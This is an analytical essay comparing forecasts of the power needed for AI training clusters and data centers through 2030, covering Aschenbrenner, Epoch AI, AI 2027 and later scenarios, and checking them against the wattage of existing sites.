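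He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", changes that let people get more use out of a model's existing abilities. Models would think for longer before answering, use a computer as a person does, and learn the background to a job as a new employee would. He argued that a second jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take models from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert who could work alone for weeks. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" on this basis.

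The comparison with school ages is loose, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, and the error bars are wide. He wrote that progress might stall if developers ran out of training data, if unhobbling fell short, or if the long trends broke, but he didn't include a shortage of electricity in that list.

Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow by 5 orders of magnitude from GPT-4. He attributed about 2 of these to better algorithms, which leaves about 3 for computing power. In his cluster table, a cluster 3 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's needs 10 GW. He considered a cluster 2 orders of magnitude above, which needs 1 GW, "very likely" by the end of 2027, and one close to 3 orders of magnitude above only plausible. If developers had stopped at 1 GW, roughly the size of the largest site in mid-2026, better algorithms would still have brought the growth in effective compute to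 4 orders of magnitude, well within his range.

In a short aside in the chapter on clusters, Aschenbrenner called it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI. His figures imply a cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024. If computation per dollar improves by 35% a year, as he assumed, $100 billion buys 6.6 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which would draw 6.6 GW. His AGI forecast therefore depends, at most, on a cluster close to the 10 GW step, and the 100 GW cluster could arrive years late without changing it.

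A power shortage at 10 GW could shift the forecast timeline, though there are ways around one. The turbines needed to generate 10 GW are a small share of world production, and a developer might not need all the power in one place. Aschenbrenner noted that the problem would be much easier if a training run could be spread over 100 locations. Each would need 100 MW, and Patel and Dean point out that a local grid may have that much to spare, whereas none has a spare 10 GW.

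Aschenbrenner expected developers to use the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to reach AGI if that proved harder than he thought. In the harder case, the turbine queue matters a great deal. He argued that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than over years, because the 2020s would bring more than ten of them and later decades far fewer. Growth would slow because spending can't rise much beyond a trillion dollars per cluster and the large gains from designing chips specially for AI will mostly be used up. Going from 10 GW to 100 GW is one of those orders of magnitude. If power supply delays that step into the 2030s, anyone who thinks AGI needs a cluster of that size has to push back their date for AGI.

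## Epoch AI's case that electricity is the first limit in 2030

In August 2024, two months after *Situational Awareness* came out, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. It examined how large a training run the available resources would allow in 2030, whereas Aschenbrenner had asked how to power the clusters that developers would want. Epoch AI estimated a limit of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, and concluded that electricity was the resource most likely to run out first.

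The existing trend leads to the same number. Training compute had grown about 4× a year, and six more years at that rate would take it from Llama 3.1's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to roughly 2 × 10²⁹. The central estimate was therefore that growth could continue at that rate until 2030, after which electricity would be the first limit to stop it.

### Four limits and the lowest of them

Epoch AI considered only what was technically feasible and left open whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It separately estimated the limits from electricity, chips, training data and the delays that restrict how fast a model can train, then converted each into a maximum size for a training run. A run has to stay within all of these limits, so the lowest one determines how large it can be.

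| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Each range is an 80% interval, and the runs last between two and nine months.

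Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. After subtracting the chips that rival companies would own and those used to serve customers, it estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The public web held about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and images, video and audio might triple the usable amount. Developers usually enlarge a model in step with its dataset, so compute rises with the square of the data, and thirty times more text supports 900 times more compute. The range for data is by far the widest, since nobody knows how much models can learn about reasoning from video. The range also leaves out synthetic data, generated by AI models for training, which could raise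 the limit a great deal.

Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns from one batch of data at a time. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the next can't start until the model has been updated. Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they help little. Even the low end of the latency limit is 15 times higher than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so latency is not a concern for 2030.

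The intervals come from a simulation that draws each uncertain input from a probability distribution, with some inputs correlated. One of the correlations looks wrong. Epoch AI reasoned that developers who are short of power will train for longer, but its published list of inputs gives run length and power growth a correlation of +0.5, which means that slower power growth tends to go with shorter runs. If the simulation used this positive correlation, its range for electricity is wider than Epoch AI's reasoning supports.

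### How much power the trend would need

To estimate demand, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. A run on trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but three changes would reduce the power needed for each FLOP:

1. Chips had been getting 1.28× more energy efficient each year, which gives a factor of 4 by 2030.
2. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would give another factor of 2.
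3. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. At that rate they would be 3 times as long by 2030, so the same work would need a third of the power.

Together these make a 24-fold saving, and 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 is about 6 GW.

The third factor, a longer training run, reduces the power needed at any moment but not the total energy used. A run drawing 6 GW for about 216 days, three times as long as Llama's, would use roughly 30 TWh, or 0.7% of what the United States generated in 2025.

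Run length is also the weakest of the three assumptions. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cited recent reports that training times for leading models had stabilized at around two months. If developers in 2030 still choose runs as short as Llama's 72 days, the saving is only 8-fold and the same compute needs 17 GW rather than 6 GW.

### How much power one campus could get

Epoch AI estimated that a developer could get 1–5 GW at a single site by 2030. The low end matched a contract Amazon had for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The high end matched press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW campus. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that 1 GW sites existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find.

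A much larger campus looked implausible. Northern Virginia, the country's main data center hub, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined capacity of 5 GW, and utilities' plans implied about 10 GW there in 2030. A single 10 GW campus would need as much power as all the region's data centers in that year. Building next to an existing power plant wouldn't help much, because although at least 27 American plants were larger than 2.5 GW, long-term contracts already committed much of their output. A new plant of more than 3 GW takes about five years to build.

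With 5 GW, a developer could still reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by training for more than 300 days. A 100-day run would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### How much power many sites could get

A developer can also split a run between data centers in different regions, each with its own power supply. Epoch AI estimated the power available for such a run in four steps:

1. American data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average, and they typically use around half their capacity. That puts their capacity at about 40 GW in 2024.
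2. Utilities and analysts expected growth of around 15% a year, which gives 90 GW in 2030.
3. Ordinary data centers, which run websites and cloud services, had about 37 GW of the total. At 8% growth a year they would need 60 GW in 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI.
4. The best-supplied company might have 33% of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

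Eight gigawatts is enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about five months. But AI's 30 GW is what remains after subtracting one large number from another, so a small change in the growth rate has a large effect. Keeping everything else the same gives:

| Yearly growth of US data center capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW |
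| 20% | 119 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

Epoch AI considered any growth rate from 10% to 30% achievable, which accounts for most of its 2–45 GW range. It also reserved a fixed 60 GW for ordinary data centers, though the researchers pointed out that cloud companies might give some of that capacity to AI if it earned more.

The 26% share is more doubtful than the growth rate. It is the product of 33%, Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024, and 80%, the share of a company's compute that goes to training. The 80% comes from a theoretical argument that a company should use about as much compute serving a model as it used to train it. If training compute grows 4× a year, serving last year's model takes one unit of compute for every four used to train the next one.

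The 8 GW figure doesn't account for the power used for experiments. If a company had a third of the 30 GW and put a quarter of its share into one run, the run would have 2.5 GW, close to the bottom of the range. Even a quarter is a larger share than the developers in Ostrovsky's examples put into one run. The 8 GW is better read as the power a company could gather for a few months if it set aside almost all its other work.

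### The assumption that supply follows the forecasts

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the power supply for data centers will grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already expected. Epoch AI used these forecasts of what would happen as a guide to what was possible, and acknowledged that this was arguably conservative. A developer that planned three to five years ahead and paid for new power stations could get much more power.

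The cost of power would not be the obstacle. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kW. Building enough gas capacity with carbon capture to supply that power would cost about $4,000, and the electricity for a nine-month run would cost about $2,000, which together is 20% of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected this share to rise to 40% by 2030 because computation per dollar was improving faster than computation per joule, so each dollar spent on chips would need more power.

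The 40% now looks too high. Without carbon capture, the same method gives about 17%. EPRI also found in 2025 that computation per dollar and per joule were improving at similar rates, about 30% and 40% a year. At those rates, the share would hardly rise.

Adding the supply in time was the harder problem. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants were waiting about five years for a grid connection. Transformers could take two years to arrive. Gas plants would need new pipelines and would make it harder for Google and Microsoft to meet their 2030 climate targets. Developers also couldn't simply outbid other customers, because regulators oversee the prices that American utilities charge. Epoch AI couldn't tell how far money would shorten these delays, so it kept to the published forecasts.

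The grid is still the main difficulty in 2026. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them. But Epoch AI was too optimistic about gas. It wrote that developers could build gas plants in under two years, which is no longer true for a buyer without a place in the turbine queue.

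Power is the first limit largely because of the cautious assumption. Epoch AI thought power might be "more malleable" than chip production. Many companies build power plants, and the United States added 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and their factories need enormous investment and scarce skills. If developers expanded the power supply well beyond the forecasts, chips would become the limit at about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is only 4.5 times the power limit, or about one more year of growth at the current rate. A training run of that size would need around 27 GW.

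The forecasts have also risen since 2024. In 2025 the grid watchdog NERC projected that summer peak demand in North America would grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than it had projected a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). A limit based on forecasts rises when forecasters raise them. But NERC's forecast is of demand, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the plants and lines to meet that demand.

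### Linking distant data centers

The top of the power range depends on training one model at many sites. Developers already do this on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, works through a much larger case. It describes a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each next to a gas plant with 300–800 MW to spare. A ring of fiber-optic cable 4,800 km long connects them. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their results and update their copies before starting the next batch. The question is whether all this communication slows the training down:

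1. The run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. It uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and takes 100 days.
2. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the model needs 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
4. Sending the results for 72 trillion parameters takes another 190 milliseconds or so, if each link carries 6 petabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

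Communication therefore takes about 0.22 seconds per update. Even if computing pauses during communication, this adds at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

Whether this works depends on batch size. The 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation from published experiments, and the largest batch that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million. With batches of that size, the model would need an update every 0.27 seconds, so adding 0.22 seconds to each update would make the run last nearly twice as long. Developers could recover some of that time by computing and communicating simultaneously. The scenario is also deliberately hard, because much of the compute in a real run would go to generating synthetic data and to trial-and-error learning, which are easier to split between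 sites.

The power supply in the scenario is less convincing than the network. The 23 plants have 10.03 GW of spare capacity in total, and the run would need all of it. Epoch AI calculated spare capacity from how much of its potential output each plant produces over a year. The largest plant, in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could because it runs only when local demand peaks. The grid needs these plants at those times, so the data centers would have to cut back or find other power. Epoch AI doubted that these particular plants would be available and used them only to show that power on this scale exists.

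Splitting a run solves several local problems. A request to connect more than 200 MW to the grid takes over 55 months. Even the country's highest-capacity transmission lines carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities are wary of building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, but they could resell a few hundred megawatts fairly easily. However, a split run needs as much total power as a run at one site. The 2–45 GW estimate from 2024 already assumed that developers could link their sites, so the later study makes that range more credible without raising it.

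Companies still prefer big campuses. Linking distant sites adds points of failure and makes the engineering harder, and laying cable across state lines requires many permits. A future training method might also need faster communication than a long-distance network can provide. Epoch AI expected developers to build the largest sites they could and to link them only when they could not grow otherwise, probably for training runs above 10 GW. It concluded that power was unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly.

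### Forecasts since 2024

Later forecasts from Epoch AI and its partners have raised the expected demand for power:

| Forecast | Largest training run in 2030 | US AI data centers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 6 GW needed, 8 GW available | 30 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | 4–16 GW | Over 50 GW |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | About 10 GW | – |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 10 GW | 100 GW |

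EPRI and Epoch AI started from about 100 MW in early 2025 and projected growth of 2.2× to 2.9× a year. They assumed that training compute would keep growing by about 4.2× a year, energy efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year, including the switch to 8-bit numbers, and runs would get 10–20% longer each year. Over six years, the last two ranges together imply a saving of 10-fold to 37-fold. The 24-fold saving from 2024 is within that range. Most of the difference between 4 GW and 16 GW therefore comes from uncertainty about efficiency and run length.

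The white paper covers demand only. EPRI stated that it had not modeled supply limits in detail and that 10 GW training runs might not be feasible by 2030, even if spread across many sites. The paper's figure of over 50 GW for all American AI is also a demand projection, based on trends in chip production and investment. Estimates from the individual methods ranged from 30 GW, if investment grew only 5% a year, to 70 GW, if chipmakers expanded aggressively.

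In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need about 10 GW by 2030 if their power use keeps growing 2.1× a year. At that rate, power use roughly doubles during 2030, so forecasts "by 2030" can differ by a factor of two because one means the start of the year and another the end. In the chapter on compute, Epoch AI sees "no impediment" from power before 2030. It is more cautious in the chapter on energy, where it expects the largest runs to reach at least several gigawatts but says that going beyond the low gigawatts might prove logistically unachievable by then. Solar panels with batteries, or off-grid gas plants, could speed up supply.

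By December 2025 Epoch AI's emphasis had shifted. Its newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that American power supply would "probably" keep up with demand, partly because companies willing to pay for chips can usually pay for power too, and partly because power can be added quickly. xAI, for example, had used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

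This is a smaller change of view than it seems, because the 2024 report also found enough power to continue the trend until 2030. But the trend now needs more power. The 10 GW in the later forecasts is above the 8 GW that the 2024 method made available, and 100 GW for AI is more than the 90 GW it allowed for all American data centers. The 100 GW is an extrapolation of demand, so it can't be used to test whether supply will be sufficient, even though applying the 26% share to it would give 26 GW for one run, which is more than enough. The sites that companies have built are better evidence, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks them with satellite images and permits.

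### No date for transformative AI

The 2024 report gives no date for transformative AI. Epoch AI wrote only that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4 in scale as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, and might bring a similar jump in ability. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI explained that it couldn't go further because benchmarks may miss the human tasks that are hardest for AI, and because nobody knows how much more compute general intelligence needs or whether it also needs new algorithms. The Direct Approach and GATE do give dates, but neither includes a limit on electricity.

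How restrictive the power limit is depends on how much compute AGI requires. Aschenbrenner's best guess for AGI included about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a training run across many sites, and 2 GW would be enough, although he expected it by 2027. Cotra's median requirement was 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software improves 3× a year throughout the 2020s, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still about ten times too small.

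## The AI 2027 compute forecast, which derives power from chip production

Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast starts with the chips that factories could make and derives the electricity those chips would use, the reverse of Epoch AI's approach. It supports the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

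### From factories to H100-equivalents

Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He derived this growth, about 2.25× a year, from two trends:

*1.35 (processing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) = 2.23*

The 1.35× annual growth rate is a historical trend from Epoch AI, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the likely standard for 2027, to be 6 times as fast as an H100 and 2.4 times as large. Performance per unit of area would then be 2.5 times as high, about what three years of growth at 1.35× a year would give.

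To estimate the growth in chip area, Dean looked for the slowest step in making an AI chip. He considered memory, packaging, and the silicon wafers on which factories print the circuits. Wafers were plentiful. AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and Dean calculated that this share would reach only about 40% by 2027 even if it doubled every year.

Packaging and memory were tighter. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5× in 2024 but planned growth of only about 1.6× a year after that. Dean expected them to beat their plans and double raw capacity each year. He divided that by 1.2, because each new generation of chips is harder to make, and arrived at growth of roughly 1.65× a year.

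### From H100-equivalents to gigawatts

Dean then multiplied the chips by the power each would need:

| End of year | H100-equivalents in the world | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 1,000 W | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | 750 W | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 700 W | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 550 W | 62 GW |

For 2027, multiplying the two middle columns gives 55 GW instead of 62 GW. The difference makes sense if 550 W applies only to chips made that year, since older chips need more power. Dean expected factories to make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. At 550 W each, they would add 33 GW, which matches the increase from 29 GW to 62 GW.

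The forecast's wattages are probably too low. Dean assumed that an H100 needs 1,000 W in a data center, whereas Epoch AI's figure is about 1,700 W, including cooling and power distribution.

Dean also estimated the leading AI company's share of this compute. He modeled the company on OpenAI and expected its share to rise from about 5% of the world total at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. That would be 15–20 million H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 GW.

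No training run in the scenario needs close to 10 GW. The largest lasts from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. During that time, the leading company has 14% of the world's 38 million H100-equivalents and uses 36% of its share for training. That comes to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.3 GW at 700 W each.

Dean forecast that experiments would grow from 4% of the company's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, when they would need about 3.5 GW. A power shortage in 2027 would fall largely on experiments and other research, because the scenario's largest training run would already be over.

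### What 3.5% of American capacity leaves out

The forecast covers electricity last, after the chips, their owners and their uses. Dean expected AI in the United States to use about 50 GW by the end of 2027, or about 3.5% of the 1,350 GW of installed capacity he projected for the country. He didn't estimate whether developers could connect that much power in time.

The share is about 10% when measured against average output, which was 506 GW in 2025. If the data centers ran at 70% of their capacity on average, they would use about 307 TWh a year, or 7% of American generation.

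These percentages compare AI with the whole power system, most of which already has customers. AI's demand is larger relative to the growth in capacity. Dean's world total rises by 53 GW between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. If five sixths of that increase is in the United States, as in his figures for 2027, American AI needs another 44 GW. Dean expected the country's entire installed capacity to grow by about 70 GW over roughly the same period.

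Average output is growing more slowly still, by about 14 GW from 2024 to 2025. In Dean's forecast, American AI grows by about 20 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, which adds about 14 GW a year to average draw. If output kept growing at the 2025 rate, AI would use all of the increase, leaving none for factories, electric cars or ordinary data centers.

### The case for starting from chips

The main defense of Dean's method is that his forecast covers less than three years. A large power plant takes about five years to build, so a developer's power for 2027 had to come mostly from existing plants, small on-site generators and projects already under way. If those were enough, chip production would determine how much compute the world had, and Dean could reasonably calculate power from chip production.

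There may well have been enough electricity, since Ostrovsky's 76 GW of spare grid capacity exceeds Dean's 50 GW, but that capacity is available only if data centers cut back during peak hours. Developers were also securing very large sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 1.7 GW at the start of 2028, an Amazon site for Anthropic 1.9 GW that March, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin 2.3 GW in May. These three total less than 6 GW, so most of the 50 GW would have to be at other sites.

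Chip sales suggest that power has not been the tighter limit so far. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Dean's figures for yearly production grow by 2.2× to 2.4×. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3× a year since 2022. Some chips may have waited for electricity, but customers would be unlikely to keep buying at this rate if many chips sat idle.

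Other organizations expected similar amounts of power. The think tank RAND projected that the world's AI data centers would need 68 GW in 2027 if chip supply kept growing exponentially, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. These figures support Dean's estimate of demand, but they are little evidence of how much electricity would be available, since RAND also extrapolated from chips and Anthropic gave its figure in a report on how the government could speed up construction.

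Chips could be an even tighter limit than Dean thought. In *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, Majkut, McGeady and colleagues estimate that supply limits would allow 80–160 million H100-equivalents and 40–90 GW of new data center demand by 2030. Their figures imply 500–560 W per H100-equivalent, almost the same as Dean's 550 W, but reach his totals about three years later. Even this slower expansion would require advanced chip manufacturing to grow by 72–96% a year.

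### Objections about power

Dean forecasts 80 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2027, with OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, using 18% of them, or about 14 million. OpenBrain would therefore need around 10 GW. Friedman, an early critic, objected on his Substack that OpenBrain would run 100 million H100-equivalents and draw 70 GW continuously, but a commenter pointed out that this is roughly the number of chips in the world.

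The objection still applies to the industry as a whole, since Dean's total for all AI is 62 GW. Another commenter wrote that the AI 2027 team had confirmed in a public question-and-answer session that its cost estimates include cooling and infrastructure. That is a good answer to the concern that the forecast omits these costs, but it doesn't settle whether the power can be available by 2027.

Dean gave a fuller answer later in 2025 in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, where he and Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies can pay enough to overcome shortages of turbines and workers. But the piece also gives a reason to expect power to be harder to get than before. For two decades, data centers mostly took over power infrastructure left behind by declining American industry, whereas now suppliers of new equipment will have to expand.

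Patel and Dean also argue that money can increase the supply of chips, because a chip factory costs little compared with what customers already pay for AI hardware, and Nvidia could afford to subsidize entire new generations of factories. If money can ease the limits on both chips and power, the forecast depends on which industry expands faster, and that can't be determined from a model that includes only chips.

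### From 435 GW to about 300 GW

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has since extended the forecast to 2030. *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, uses the new totals as its starting point. It cites a 2025 estimate by the project that AI worldwide will reach 435 GW by 2030, and links the figure to a spreadsheet.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with Dean's original text. Going from 62 GW at the end of 2027 to 435 GW at the end of 2030 requires growth of about 1.9× a year. Dean expected wafer scarcity after 2027 to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. If that happens while processing power per unit of area keeps growing 1.35× a year and energy efficiency 1.26×, the 33 GW added in 2027 would be followed by 44, 59 and 79 GW in the next three years, for a total of about 245 GW at the end of 2030.

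The project's newer estimate is closer to this. A preview of *Europe 2031* gave it as 300 GW by 2030 and extended it to 373 GW in 2031. The published version drops the 300 GW figure but keeps the 2031 total. Global AI compute grew 3.4× a year in the past and grows about 2.2× a year now. *Europe 2031* forecasts that this rate will fall to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that make advanced chips.

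*Europe 2031* takes its world total from the AI Futures Project's forecast, so it isn't independent evidence for that forecast. Its own research is about each region's share of the compute. The project assumed that the United States would have 84% by the end of the decade and China nearly all the rest. *Europe 2031* counted announced sites in other countries and put the American share at about 70%.

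These shares of 300 GW imply that American AI would use 210 GW (at 70%) or 252 GW (at 84%). The research firm BNEF expects all US data centers, including those that don't run AI, to need 194 GW in 2035 (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). The AI Futures Project's lower forecast has American AI passing that level about five years earlier. BNEF's forecast may well move closer to it, since BNEF had raised its figure by 83% in seven months.

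### Chipmaking machines or power grids

The machines in short supply, made only by ASML in the Netherlands, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. *Europe 2031* builds on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onward, they could produce enough chips to draw 780–870 GW.

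The EUV machines also have to make chips for other uses, and memory or packaging may run short first. *Europe 2031* therefore takes half of the machines' theoretical output, or 390–430 GW, as a conservative upper bound. The forecast needs slightly less, 343 GW of new chips, to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. That is 39–44% of the theoretical output.

These totals are in gigawatts, but they measure chips by the electricity the chips would use. As in Dean's original forecast, nobody has checked them against the electricity available. *Europe 2031* assumes that building more data centers in Europe would leave the world total unchanged, because chip factories are already running near capacity. It adds in a footnote that data centers might open sooner if European sites could get power faster than sites elsewhere, but it treats even the direction of the effect as uncertain.

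There are good reasons to think chipmaking will be the tighter limit in the long run. Enverus, an energy analytics company, argues that enough money can expand power, land and cooling, whereas making more advanced wafers requires installing more EUV machines. Dylan Patel thinks data centers are much faster to build than chip factories. In remarks reported by Longport, he said the most immediate bottleneck in chipmaking was clean rooms, the dust-free halls where factories make chips, and that EUV machines might eventually become the main bottleneck instead.

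The International Energy Agency sees the grid as the more serious problem. It expects data centers' power demand to double by 2030 and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (reported in Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). In *Europe 2031*, AI's power grows more than tenfold between the start of 2026 and 2031. If the agency is right that grids are the real bottleneck, chip supply alone can't explain the gap between the two projections.

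Over five or ten years, a power shortage should still be easier to relieve than a shortage of EUV machines, because electricity has many suppliers and the machines have only one.

### The scenario that appeared instead of AI 2030

The preview of *Europe 2031* said the 300 GW forecast would appear in a scenario called *AI 2030*, but no scenario with that title seems to have come out. The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), is a policy proposal that describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement between the two countries, which may explain the earlier title.

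In this plan, electricity use helps inspectors find data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that most AI chips are in enormous buildings that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) likewise lists conspicuous power infrastructure among the reasons governments could enforce a deal.

In the scenario, governments around 2030 track every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which Hamamoto gives as about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 150 GW at Dean's figure of 550 W each. At 1 kW each, which is what a GB200 needs per H100-equivalent with cooling, they would need 280 GW, close to the project's figure of 300 GW.

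By 2034, the world in the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents. If energy efficiency improved by 1.26× a year from Dean's 2027 level, each would need about 110 W. Together they would need about 6,500 GW, 13 times the average electricity output of the United States in 2025. The scenario's economy is also growing at an unprecedented rate by then, with real GDP rising about 50% in 2032 as robot production increases rapidly.

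## Why the power figures differ, and how they compare with what has been built

Situational Awareness puts the largest training cluster of 2030 at 100 GW, about 17 times the roughly 6 GW that Epoch AI forecasts for the largest training run that year. Both forecasts assume that training compute will grow to roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, but they differ on how many chips that takes and how much electricity each chip uses.

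### From 100 GW to 6 GW

| Forecast | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, largest cluster in 2030 | 100 million | 1,000 | 100 GW |
| Epoch AI, largest training run in 2030 | Almost 20 million | About 300 | 6 GW |
| AI 2027, all AI at the end of 2027 | 100 million | 550 (chips made in 2027) | 62 GW |

Between the first two rows, the number of chips accounts for a factor of about 5 and the watts for a little over 3.

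Most of the difference in chips comes from assumptions about how developers will train. Aschenbrenner scaled up GPT-4's cluster 10,000 times, which gives 100 million chips. Epoch AI assumed that training runs three times as long and 8-bit numbers would cut the number of chips needed to a sixth, which would reduce 100 million to about 17 million.

The 300 W is a less reliable figure, because it comes from dividing 6 GW by a chip count that Epoch AI estimated separately. The steps behind the 6 GW imply fewer chips that each use more power:

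1. Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s, so a run 5,000 times larger would need 80 million.
2. Longer runs and 8-bit numbers reduce that to about 13 million.
3. A fourfold gain in energy efficiency reduces the 1,700 W that each H100 needs to 425 W.
4. Thirteen million H100-equivalents at 425 W draw about 5.7 GW.

By this count, chips account for a factor of 7.5 in the gap between the forecasts, and watts for a factor of 2.4. The largest single item is the factor of 3 for longer runs, which is also the weakest of Epoch AI's assumptions. Without it, the gap would shrink from 17-fold to sixfold.

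The 550 W that Dean used in the AI 2027 forecast falls between the other two figures, but it describes chips made in 2027. At the 1.26× yearly improvement he assumed, it would drop to about 275 W by the end of 2030, close to Epoch AI's number. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects a similar decline, from 1,400 W in 2024 to 249 W in 2030. Situational Awareness instead uses 1,000 W throughout. Aschenbrenner thought efficiency would improve only slowly once chipmakers had finished specializing their chips for AI and moved to the lowest workable precision. He also noted that cooling, networking and storage would still need power.

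### Watts per chip at working sites

Late November 2026 figures from Epoch AI make it possible to check these assumptions against the five largest sites:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 |
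| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle is the outlier because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. Cooling and power distribution add 20–40%, which brings the other four sites to roughly 1,000–1,200 W. Aschenbrenner's 1,000 W was therefore about right for 2026, and Dean's 700 W for that year was about a third too low.

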